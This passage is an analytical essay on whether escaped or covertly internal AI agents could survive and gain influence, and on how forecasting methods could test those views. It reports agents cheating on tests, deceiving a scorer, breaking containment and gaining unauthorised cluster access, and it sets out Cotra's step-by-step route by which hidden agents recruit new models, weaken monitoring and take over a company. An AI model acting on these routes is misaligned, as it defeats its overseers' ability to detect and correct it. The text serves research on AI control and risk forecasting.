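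On this view, the population of escaped AIs should shrink or level off early. Their number could still rise for a while as hardware gets cheaper, so their share of the world's AI computing is a better test than a count. That share should stay tiny and decline, except perhaps during a slowdown.

The absence of escaped agents so far supports these predictions only weakly, because the predictions are about what happens after an escape. Nobody has yet been able to measure the lifetime, income or growth of a fully escaped agent.

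## The case that the first foothold would be inside an AI company

Both positions so far assume that a dangerous AI would leave its developer. Some researchers think the decisive event would be a lasting rogue internal deployment, a hidden group of agents inside an AI company, and treat escape onto the open internet as secondary. They can accept nearly everything Ngo said about how little hardware and money an escaped AI would have, because agents that stayed inside the company would have plenty of both.

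Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* uses the AI safety term "rogue deployment" for any copy of a model that runs without its developer's safety measures. Examples include an AI secretly running itself in the developer's data centre, an AI that has copied itself to outside servers, and a stolen model that the thief runs. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* argues that a rogue deployment inside the company can be substantially worse than one outside.

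### What an AI would have inside the company

An escaped AI has to obtain its weights, find hardware and pay for it. Inside the company, its weights are already loaded on machines the company has bought, and the company pays for the electricity. Wiblin (2026) gives this access to compute as a reason for an AI to attack an AI company.

Ngo's argument that escaped AIs would fall behind newer models also seems weaker for agents inside a leading company, because they would be close to each new model before the public had heard of it. They might also benefit from trust, since companies are giving AI agents more of the work and access that employees have.

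Redwood Research describes an extreme case in which an AI uses about a quarter of a company's computing power unnoticed and can tamper with anything else running there. Such an AI would in effect control the company's core operations, including the research meant to make later models safe. But Redwood calls the viability of rogue internal deployments "quite unclear" and asks security experts to study it.

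The same post ranks internal deployments first among the threats to guard against, sabotage of the work that companies give their AIs second, and an AI stealing its own weights third. This ranking assumes a developer willing to pause for about six months to reduce the risk. If a pause of more than five years seemed likely, weight theft might move up to second, because an escaped AI would then have time to catch up. Greenblatt made much the same point about slowdowns in his exchange with Ngo. So how much escape matters compared with an internal foothold depends partly on whether the companies keep racing.

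### Cotra's argument

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who co-wrote the investigation of the July case, made the most detailed version of this argument in August 2026. She expanded on it in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*. It has roughly six steps:

1. Agents want more resources than their task allows. The July agents had fixed budgets and apparently lacked the permissions to start new agents. Cotra thinks they would probably have done so if one of them had found an easy way.
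2. A later group starts agents that no human has launched. There might be 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 of them, using a small share of the company's computers.
3. The company trains new models every few weeks. The group tries to recruit each one, or to influence its training so that it favours the group.
4. The newer, more capable members protect and enlarge the deployment, partly by weakening the systems that are supposed to catch it.
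5. The company meanwhile hands more of its work to AI agents, including AI research, until the group in effect controls the company and the development of later models.
6. Governments and armed forces may by then depend fully on these models, which could let the group seize "hard power".

Events in July give the third step some support. Cotra said that, according to OpenAI's report, agents based on a different model found the earlier agents' message board on 19 July and built on their work. So agents based on one model can continue a project that another model's agents began. But the later agents seem to have been facing the same kind of test, so they had their own reasons to use what they found. The events are therefore much weaker evidence that a new model would join a group whose aims it didn't share.

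It is also unclear why agents that wanted to pass a test would end up running a company. Cotra answers that a rogue deployment would evolve. It might begin as a group that helps agents with impossible tasks, and gradually turn into one that works mainly to keep itself going. *Personality Self-Replicators* makes a similar evolutionary argument. Both arguments have the same gap, since nobody has observed a group of agents change its aims in this way over months.

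Cotra thinks agents inside an AI company might also have reasons to set up helpers outside it, using either their own weights or an open-weight model instructed to assist the group inside. She concentrates on internal deployments because she thinks they are the most likely to end in a full takeover. That is a claim about which foothold would do the most harm, and it doesn't establish which would come first. The better argument that the first foothold would be internal is that the agents already run inside the company and would have to do extra work to leave.

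### What she forecast

Cotra's forecast covers only the foothold, a covert, persistent deployment within the AI company. In a late-August post quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, she said she thought frontier agents, meaning those built on the most advanced models, "will likely be capable of establishing such a rogue deployment in six months", or by around the end of February 2027.

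Whether the forecast comes true depends a lot on what "persistent" means, and she didn't say how long a deployment would have to last. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had already concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones. If any brief foothold counted, the forecast would have been close to true when she made it.

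On the Dwarkesh Podcast she said that agents might already have the ability and, if not, would quite likely have it within six months, but she added the condition "unless there's a dramatic improvement in the security posture". OpenAI had announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring shortly before Platformer's article. If agents still can't establish a lasting foothold by March 2027, that could be because the models improved more slowly than she expected or because the company's defences improved faster.

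In the same post, Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was judging how far the agents' conduct had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. Her starting point was the typical cheating of six months earlier, when single agents altered tests to make them pass. By July, more than a thousand agents were working together on long projects to deceive a scorer. The remark is easy to confuse with the forecast, but the 50% is not a probability or half of a timetable, and no observation by February could confirm or refute it.

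At least one reader took Cotra to mean a takeover within six months, and objected that most ways of seizing power would not be available that soon. On 30 August, in response to questions, she expanded this part of the post to explain the route through the AI company. In the expanded text, the six months applies only to the ability to establish a foothold. She calls the rest of the route plausible but gives no date for it.

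### Whether a foothold would last

A company dealing with an AI on its own machines has a big advantage over anyone hunting an escaped one, because it can switch off whatever it finds without help from foreign police or thousands of private hardware owners. For example, the July agents' successors gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but according to Cotra they were "really loud" about it, and OpenAI quickly shut them down.

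In early 2026 David Rein, working with METR, spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining how a malicious Claude might start a rogue deployment. According to Wiblin, Rein thought the company might well miss any single rogue action, but that a model would need many of them to achieve anything and would be caught within days, or at most weeks. The company could then undo most of what the model had done.

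For Cotra's third step, the foothold has to survive until the next model arrives. If the company has the same chance d of finding it each week, the chance that it lasts w weeks is

P(lasts w weeks) = (1 − d)ʷ

If d is 50%, roughly Rein's estimate, the foothold has about a 6% chance of lasting four weeks. If d is 5%, it has about an 81% chance of lasting four weeks, 26% of lasting half a year and 7% of lasting a full year. Cotra said it wasn't obvious that a group would get caught if AI progress took twice as long, but on these figures the delay would help the company a lot. For her to be right, d has to fall as the group gains better models, and fall faster than the company gets better at looking for it.

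She expects this because people will understand less and less of what goes on inside the companies. Agents will do huge amounts of authorised work, and they make enough ordinary mistakes that a strange result need not arouse suspicion. Investigators will themselves rely on AI to read the records. She thinks a company may therefore find little of what it would need to switch off.

Size is a problem for agents inside the company too. A few hundred agents might go unnoticed but would have little influence. A group using a quarter of the hardware would be powerful but hard to miss, because AI companies are always short of computing power and have good reason to track its use. Redwood Research thinks deployments of that size are most plausible once AIs already do most AI research on their own. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, whom Wiblin cites, put a 60% chance on some company handing AI development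 over to its own model by the end of 2028. The later steps could therefore come years after February 2027, if they come at all, and a successful first step would be weak evidence of how likely they are.

### Whether agents would try

An agent that could set up a lasting deployment might never try to. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* argues against calling the July agents rogue, because OpenAI had turned off the models' safety mechanisms to see how far they could go in a hacking test. If that explains their conduct, then their conduct is weak evidence of how agents doing a company's everyday work would behave.

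Cotra thinks the impossible tasks mattered more than the hacking. She pointed to a biology task in OpenAI's account where the agent lacked a tool it needed. That agent also broke out of its containment and cheated. This weakens the objection, since agents doing ordinary work will often be given tasks they can't complete. But nobody has rerun the July test to separate these causes, and OpenAI has shut down the main model involved. Cheating on a task also falls far short of building a hidden organisation.

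The July agents barely thought about humans, let alone made long-term plans to deceive them. Cotra calls this the most comforting part of the case. But the agents took their plans from a paper that described an automated check of their work, and she suspects that this is why they paid humans so little attention. If the paper had described human reviewers, she thinks, the agents would probably have launched an equally ambitious effort against them. Her explanation is a reasonable guess, which researchers could test in a sealed environment by telling some agents that a program will check their work and others that people will.

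### Evidence in company logs

If this position is right, an AI's survival on rented servers is the wrong thing to watch. If an agent failed to last a week outside a company, we would learn almost nothing about agents that already had hardware and a model. Even long survival outside would bear mainly on Wijk's claim. An outside agent would matter here chiefly if it were helping a group inside a company.

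The useful evidence is in the company's own records, which could show whether any agents were running that no employee had started or approved, how long they had been running, and whether they had affected the training of a later model. A foothold that routine monitoring caught within an hour would support the sceptics, while one that someone found by chance after four months and two model releases would be very strong evidence for Cotra's early steps.

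Outsiders rarely see such records. The public learned of the July case largely because the agents attacked another company, and Cotra fears that a foothold confined to its developer might never become public. The outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not examine the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Linch argues in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* that the most powerful and least guarded models will always be inside the leading companies, and wants outside auditors to monitor all internal deployments.

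This secrecy makes a lack of visible signs hard to interpret. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, wrote that the public evidence was consistent with the agents having set up a lasting deployment inside OpenAI after 12 July. He doubted that they had, because "we'd see the fires from space by now". That is a good reason to doubt a large, destructive deployment, but a poor reason to doubt the small, quiet kind that Cotra describes. But if a lack of visible signs can never count against her position, outsiders cannot test it.

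Exercises like Rein's avoid this problem because they don't depend on catching a real rogue deployment. METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment of the companies in late 2026, before Cotra's deadline. If newer models still made mistakes that would get them caught within days, her forecast would look too early. It would look about right if the estimated time to detection had grown from weeks to many months, even if no agent had attempted a rogue deployment.

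## Which observations would divide the positions

The three positions diverge at different steps between escape and lasting influence, and each implies different observations at those steps.

| Link | If escaped AIs would persist | If they would stay marginal | If the first foothold is inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting out | Breakouts happen | Breakouts happen | Breakouts happen, though agents gain little by leaving |
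| Hardware | Agents keep finding hosts that ask few questions | Agents find some hardware, but less once sellers start checking identities | Agents use the company's own machines |
| Payment | Some agents cover their costs for months | Income is small, comes mostly from crime and falls when better models come out | The company pays without knowing it |
| Removal | Some agents outlast a serious search, or return after it | Most agents disappear within months of a search starting | A hidden group lasts until the next model arrives |
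| Mattering | Numbers hold steady or, on METR's view, grow | The agents' share of the world's AI computing stays tiny and shrinks | The group influences how later models are trained |

All three sides expect breakouts, so another one would not count against any of them. They disagree most about removal. If agents were still running a year after hosting companies and several governments began a serious search, anyone who expected quick removal would be wrong. Wijk would be wrong if every such group of agents vanished within weeks.

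The last column is about footholds inside companies, and Cotra could be right about those whichever side in the other two columns is right about agents outside companies.

### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a technique called double crux for disagreements like this. Two people who disagree about a claim look for a second claim, called a crux, that they also disagree about. The person who believes the first claim would give it up if the crux turned out false, and the person who rejects it would accept it if the crux turned out true. They then investigate the crux instead, which should be easier to check. If it is still too vague, they look for another crux beneath it, until they reach something they can look up or test.

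The two sides first have to make the original claim concrete, which may remove part of the disagreement. Wijk and Ngo could argue about whether some escaped early AIs would still be running a year into a serious search. Arguing about whether "escaped AIs would be a serious problem" would be less useful, because Wijk doesn't claim that they would do significant damage. A plausible double crux for the survival question is whether agents can keep getting hardware while investigators are looking for them. Wijk thought this nearly impossible to prevent, and Ngo thought payments for computing were relatively easy to stop. If agents did keep getting hardware, Ngo would have a reason to expect survival.

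The technique works less well when someone has several independent reasons for a belief, which is a particular problem when the dispute is over a chain of claims. A person who thinks an AI could escape, survive and matter needs every claim to hold, so refuting one is enough to change their mind, but a person who doubts three of the claims can concede one and remain almost as doubtful as before.

Two people may also break the problem down differently. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests using the other person's breakdown and filling in one's own probabilities. If Ngo and Wijk both assigned probabilities to the six claims, they could see where their numbers differed most. This would help less with Cotra, whose route to danger doesn't depend on several of them.

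### How far an observation should move someone

Double crux treats beliefs as things people either hold or drop, but most people in this dispute have degrees of confidence. Bayes' rule is the standard tool for updating these, and it is simplest in odds. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9.

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the observation is not evidence for or against the claim, however surprising it is.

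The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. One person gives an 80% probability to the claim that an escaped early AI could survive, and another gives it 10%. They agree to watch a 30-day trial in which an agent has to fund its own operation. Both think the agent would have a 50% chance of success if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false, so success has a likelihood ratio of 10. Success would raise the second person's odds from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53%. Failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. Both also think a breakout would have a 90% chance of happening if the claim is true and a 70% chance if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

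| What they see | First person | Second person | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 10% | 70 |
| The trial succeeds | 98% | 53% | 45 |
| The trial fails | 68% | 6% | 62 |
| A breakout | 84% | 12.5% | 71 |

The breakout would leave these two people's views very slightly further apart. Both had thought a breakout likely whether or not an escaped AI could survive, so they would learn little about survival from it. About nine independent breakouts would have the same effect as one successful trial. In practice it would take more, because breakouts from the same company and the same kind of test are far from independent.

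Failure in the trial moves them less than success, because even an agent that could survive would fail half the time.

One trial doesn't bring them to agreement either. The first person's odds start out 36 times as high as the second's and stay 36 times as high after any observation whose likelihood ratio both accept. Their probabilities converge only when enough evidence pushes both towards 0% or both towards 100%. A second, independent success would take them to 99.8% and 92%, a difference that would hardly matter in practice.

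The example also assumes that the two people agree on the likelihoods. Suppose the second person objects that nobody was trying to shut the agent down, so it could well have covered its own costs for 30 days even if no agent could survive a search. They might then replace the 0.05 with 0.4. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.25, and a success moves them from 10% to only 12%. The objection is reasonable, but if they raise it only after the agent has succeeded, nobody can tell whether it is an excuse. Both people therefore need to write down their likelihoods before the trial starts.

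### What a question is worth

A large likelihood ratio isn't enough to make an observation worth waiting for, since it may be very unlikely to happen. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and use predictions, has a measure that takes both into account. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe the value of information (VOI) of a question as how much a person expects its answer to change their view of a larger question. If C is the possible event and U is the larger outcome, then

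VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures the distance between a new probability q and an old one p. D is zero if the person's view doesn't change. The most valuable question possible is one whose answer reveals for certain whether U will happen, so FRI usually gives a question's VOI as a percentage of that maximum.

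In the example, the trial is worth about 17% of the maximum to the first person and 20% to the second, while the breakout is worth about 5% and 3%. About four-fifths of the breakout's value comes from the possibility that it doesn't happen. The two people thought a breakout was 86% and 72% likely, so its absence would surprise them and lower their estimates to 57% and 4%.

The trial also meets the condition that the two sides expect different results. The first person gives the agent a 41% chance of success, and the second gives it 9.5%.

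### An attempt to find the cruxes

FRI first tried this with real people in 2022, in a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants were specialists and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although they had incentives to share their best arguments.

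In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran a smaller, more intensive follow-up, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 people in the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

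This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views and propose cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The organisers had about 250 ideas for cruxes, from which they selected 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes and four for forecasts of about an hour.

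The median sceptic's estimate of the probability of catastrophe rose from 0.1% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed it to how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

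The question that would do most to bring the sceptical and concerned groups closer to agreement was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar organisation would conclude that leading AI models could devise effective strategies for replicating autonomously, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". Some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. No other question was the best crux for more than seven pairs.

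But the effect was small. The report works through the pair whose result was in the middle:

| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an evaluator finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if an evaluator finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if no evaluator does | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

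Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer to this question, the best crux in the study, would reduce the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 points on average, or by about 5%. They measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. A simple average of the two possible gaps is about 21.7 points, so the reduction is around one point on either calculation.

Finding the abilities would widen the gap between this pair, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly more worried at all. The expected agreement comes entirely from the other outcome, in which years pass without such a finding and the concerned participant becomes a little less worried. This is some evidence against the hope that a clear demonstration of self-replication would unite everyone.

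This sceptic's view was unusually hard to change, though. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but gave the finding only a 1% chance. FRI uses the term "red flags" for events like this, which would change someone's view a lot if they happened. A red flag can have a low VOI because the person thinks it so improbable. If it happens anyway, the sceptics should change their views a good deal more than you would expect from the average.

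The participants also disagreed about what the finding would mean. One sceptic pointed out that a model might only barely have the three abilities, that having them isn't the same as using them, and that the news would probably lead people to strengthen their defences. Some concerned participants would have become more worried because dangerous AI would seem closer, while others would have become less worried because testing good enough to reveal the abilities by 2030 would be a sign of competence.

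Some questions would have widened the disagreement between the groups. The worst was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Ngo and Soares, would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. The concerned group would have found this extremely informative, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would have ignored it. Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. That is a reasonable way to learn from others, but an observation can't settle a dispute if only one side accepts it as evidence.

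Learning the answer to a question about cyberattacks would barely have changed either group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. The median concerned participant gave the event in the question a 20% chance of happening, and would have put the risk of catastrophe at 21% whether or not it happened.

### Asking experts for better questions

For *Conditional Trees*, FRI looked for informative questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters individually for about an hour each. It offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

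An interview started with the person's probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewer then asked for an event that was at least 10% likely to happen fairly soon, such as by 2030, and that would change this probability substantially. Next, the interviewer asked what later event would change the probability again if the first one had happened. The answers form a tree, with a probability on each branch. This method suits an argument made of successive steps because the person has to say what would follow if an early step succeeded.

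The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters, all from the sceptical side of the adversarial collaboration, spent about a minute rating each question, and then about 20 minutes on each of a shorter list. They also rated some of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. For later questions, the difference was similar in size but could easily have been due to chance.

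Even the best questions were worth fairly little. The best overall, about AI causing large numbers of deaths while society responds badly, was worth an average of 6.3% of the maximum. The best for 2030 was worth 3.6%, and both superforecasters and experts ranked it first among the 2030 questions. It concerns whether AI systems will have kept large numbers of people from their money, from voting or from moving freely, which could happen without any AI escaping.

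The results for individual questions are shaky, because one person can easily dominate the answers of eight. But one question relevant to the escape dispute, labelled "AI autonomous purchasing", ranked second among the 2030 questions for the experts and last for the superforecasters. On average, the experts would have raised their estimate of extinction risk by a factor of 1.6 if the answer turned out to be yes, and the superforecasters wouldn't have changed theirs. The researchers had picked the question at random from those that did badly in the first round, to check their filter. The experts' high ranking suggests that a quick screening can throw away good questions, including some about whether agents can act as customers.

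The other question is whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power, for example by hacking, spreading itself or acquiring significant resources. The superforecasters would have multiplied their estimate of the risk by 2.4 if this happened. OpenAI has already shut down the main model in the July case. That would be a much milder event than most people probably had in mind, and whether it counts depends on the exact resolution criteria and on whether agents trying to get a passing mark were seeking power.

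In *Conditional Trees* (2024), FRI posted four of the best questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site where anyone can predict whether each event will happen and how it would change the risk.

### Do worldviews make early evidence useless?

The adversarial collaboration gives good reason to doubt that early observations can settle the dispute. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. They also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, to which the concerned group gave more weight. Events by 2030 are unlikely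 to overturn these habits of thought, and no single near-term question explained more than about 5–10% of the disagreement.

Scientists who have taken part in adversarial collaborations describe a similar experience. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely gave up their original theory, but they often understood better when it applied.

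People also can't settle the dispute by waiting to see which group predicts better. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up from September 2025, checked 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts had been about equally accurate overall, so people with very different views of the year 2100 can be equally accurate about the next three years.

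The objection is weaker for the escape dispute than for the extinction dispute. Many other steps separate self-replication in 2030 from extinction by 2100, and the sceptics doubted several of them, including whether AI would want to kill everyone and whether it could. An agent that covers its own costs while people hunt it would almost establish that escaped AIs can survive. This is why the illustrative trial scored 17–20% of the maximum, while the median participant's best question in the real study scored 5% in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics. The trial's score depends on invented likelihoods, but a narrower and nearer question should make higher scores easier to reach.

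Arithmetic also explains part of the small effect. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently expect to become much more worried. If they thought they had more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, their present estimate would already have to be above 0.1%. Where the two sides of the escape dispute have given numbers, those numbers are mostly less extreme, so their estimates could change more.

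The study also asked about one event at a time, and several together might change forecasts more. Some evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's later panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. But "rapid" means AI that matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, which is a broad scenario rather than a single observation. The survey closed in June 2026, before the July breakout, so it can't show how that event affected anyone's views.

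The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports another survey of the same panel, from April and May 2026. Both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 over the previous nine months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that recent events don't affect worldviews. This doesn't show that the groups came closer together, since both could have raised their expectations by the same amount.

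People's worldviews can also affect the likelihoods they assign. Someone who thinks AI is harmless will tend to assume that any alarming result is a technicality, while someone who thinks it is dangerous will imagine the worst version. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that this happened with some of their questions. A narrower question, such as "Did the agents keep running after 90 days of active pursuit by a team with a stated budget?", leaves both people much less to imagine than "Can AI evade being shut down?"

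A harder problem is that safe and dangerous futures may look alike early on, whatever anyone's worldview. EleutherAI, an AI research group, modelled a contest between cooperative AI systems and uncooperative ones that help to produce more of their own kind. The model is closest to Cotra's position because the contest takes place in the work of building new AI. In the model, observed misbehaviour usually rises along with actual misbehaviour, but uncooperative systems also weaken the monitoring, and every good path has a bad path that looks almost the same. The model depends on many uncertain estimates and on the simplifying assumption that all misbehaviour spreads itself, so it is more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting what will happen.

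It points to two measurements. The first is retesting older models with newer methods, which would show how much misbehaviour the original tests missed. If they missed a lot, a clean record inside an AI company would be weak evidence against a hidden foothold. The second is the reproduction number of uncooperative behaviour, meaning how much new misbehaviour each instance leads to through all routes, including autonomous replication. For escaped agents this is close to R, the average number of copies each one makes before removal, so measuring R under realistic pursuit would bear directly on the dispute between METR and Ngo.

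## How to state a prediction so that it can be checked

Pre-registration means publishing predictions, and the method of judging them, before anyone knows the result. Two people who write down their likelihoods before a trial starts are doing a small version of this.

Medical trials show why a prediction should be fixed in advance. Suppose a drug does nothing, and its trial measures 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one looks like a benefit is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A researcher who reports only that outcome has produced a false finding without inventing any data. Leaving out patients whose results don't fit, stopping the trial when the numbers look good or rewriting the hypothesis to match the results has much the same effect. A pre-registered plan names the main outcome in advance, so readers can see whether the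 researchers switched to another. It also leaves a public record that the trial existed, even if a disappointing result is never published.

Registering trials in advance may have a large effect on their results. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared big trials of heart-disease drugs and supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had supported. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers were registering their trials in advance, only 2 did. Other things changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

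People who argue about AI escape have at least as much freedom as those researchers. After the July case, one person can point out that the agents broke out, and another that they never left OpenAI's computers. Unless they said beforehand which of these would count, neither has to concede. Pre-registration would hold them to a test, but it doesn't ensure that the test bears on what they disagree about.

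### What to write down

A forecast that others can check needs an event, a deadline, a judge, a source of data and a probability. For the forecast to help settle a dispute, each side also needs to state how much the result would change its view.

A prediction in *The Next Ecology*, a 2026 forum post, has a deadline but leaves the event and its probability unclear. Its author suspects "we will see self-replicating weights by the end of 2027". Weights are a file and can't copy themselves, so readers have to guess what the event is and whether a laboratory demonstration would count. "Suspect" could mean 30% or 90%.

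Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, were much more exact. They asked forecasters to imagine that a study at the end of 2025 found that the best AI models let 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, develop the most powerful kind of software exploit. Given that result, the median estimate of the chance that a worm (malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself) would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti think both dates now look too late because of Anthropic's Mythos model. They don't think AI has reached the level yet, since no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available, but they find it hard to rule out that such a version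 would reach it. Even a prediction this precise can't be checked unless someone runs the study.

The choice of judge matters most when the result is close. On Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money, the question *When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent?* depends on the first evidence that its author finds "compelling (to me)". That standard is good enough there, but in a real dispute the losing side could say that it didn't find the evidence compelling. The *Long list of AI questions* leaves some answers to a "resolution council" instead. Wijk and Ngo could each name one member of such a council and let those two choose a third.

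The data source limits which events a forecast can cover. If a question relies on press reports, a NO means only that nobody reported the event. Inferring that the event didn't happen is fairly safe for a worm on thousands of home computers, but not for a hidden group of agents inside an AI company, because the company holds the logs.

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, points out that attaching a probability to a prediction lets people who turn out to be wrong see whether they were confidently wrong or just guessing. He made a list of about 30 questions on the future of AI for readers to practise on.

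People rarely write down in advance how much an observation would change their estimate, but *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* shows how to do it. In this survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters, the median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median respondent didn't expect models to match the virologists until after 2030. The researchers then ran the comparison and found that models already did. The experts had said in advance that such a result would be bad news, so it is harder for them to dismiss it now. They could still fairly reply that it was only one of the abilities that the 1.5% estimate assumed.

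### Scoring

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. In its common form for yes-or-no events,

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the probability that someone gave, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

The two people in the earlier example gave the 30-day trial a 41% and a 9.5% chance of success. They score 0.168 and 0.009 if the agent fails, and 0.348 and 0.819 if it succeeds (lower is better). The second person does slightly better if the agent fails, which both think is more likely, and much worse if it succeeds.

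Exaggerating worsens a person's expected score under this rule. If the first person believes 41%, reporting 41% should score about 0.24 on average, while reporting 80% to make a point should score about 0.39.

A single result is weak evidence of who forecasts better, because an event with a 41% chance fails to happen more often than not. Scores become informative over dozens of questions, and the dispute about escape may not produce that many clear events before it starts to matter. This is a reason to split the dispute into small questions with short deadlines, and to record the promised updates, which can be useful after just one result.

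### Metaculus's test for an AI virus

One of the more careful public forecasting questions is Metaculus' *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet*, from about January 2025. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* copies its conditions for a parallel market. The answer is YES if credible sources report, before 1 January 2030, that an AI system built on a language model or something similar has copied itself to at least 50 devices. Most of the additional conditions in the fine print each exclude a particular false alarm.

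| Condition | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| At least 50 devices | A single demonstration copy |
| At least 10 of them under a different owner | Spread within one company or laboratory |
| At least one copy that was live and copied itself again | One machine sending out files that never run |
| No reliance on continuing human control | A hacker who has to signal the AI to keep spreading |
| Accident and deliberate release both count | Nothing |

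The ownership rule has already proved useful. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, announced that self-sustaining and self-replicating AI viruses "are here". A team from the software company ServiceNow, the Vector Institute and the universities of Toronto and Cambridge had built a prototype that uses AI models to get into computers and then runs the models on those computers' chips. It did so in a network that the researchers had set up for the purpose, so it is a clear NO under the Metaculus rules.

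Other cases would be harder to judge. The ten outside devices could apparently all belong to one other company, so an agent that openly rented 40 servers from one hosting firm and 10 from another might qualify without breaking into anything, although the fine print describes the devices as "infected". The rules also don't specify whether each copy needs its own model. Fifty copies of an OpenClaw agent's text files might count, even if they all sent their requests to one AI company that could cut them off in an afternoon.

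The question tests the middle of the chain, where an AI has to repeatedly copy itself and find machines to run on without help. It doesn't test whether an AI can escape from its developer, because the answer would still be YES if a criminal released a worm based on an open-weight model. It also doesn't test whether an AI can pay for machines, because hijacked ones count.

The question's largest gap is that it doesn't specify how long the copies must survive. If all 50 vanished within an hour, the answer would still be YES. Wijk, Ngo and Cotra could all give YES an 80% chance without resolving any of their disagreements, so a YES would have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the dispute over removal. A NO would be somewhat more informative, because METR's picture of thousands or millions of replicating agents would look less plausible if nobody had seen even 50 copies by 2030.

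Manifold's traders put the chance at 82% in April 2025. That figure is out of date. Since then, the laboratory worm and the July breakout have probably made a YES more likely, but the time left has fallen from almost five years to about three. Even a current price would be weak evidence about survival.

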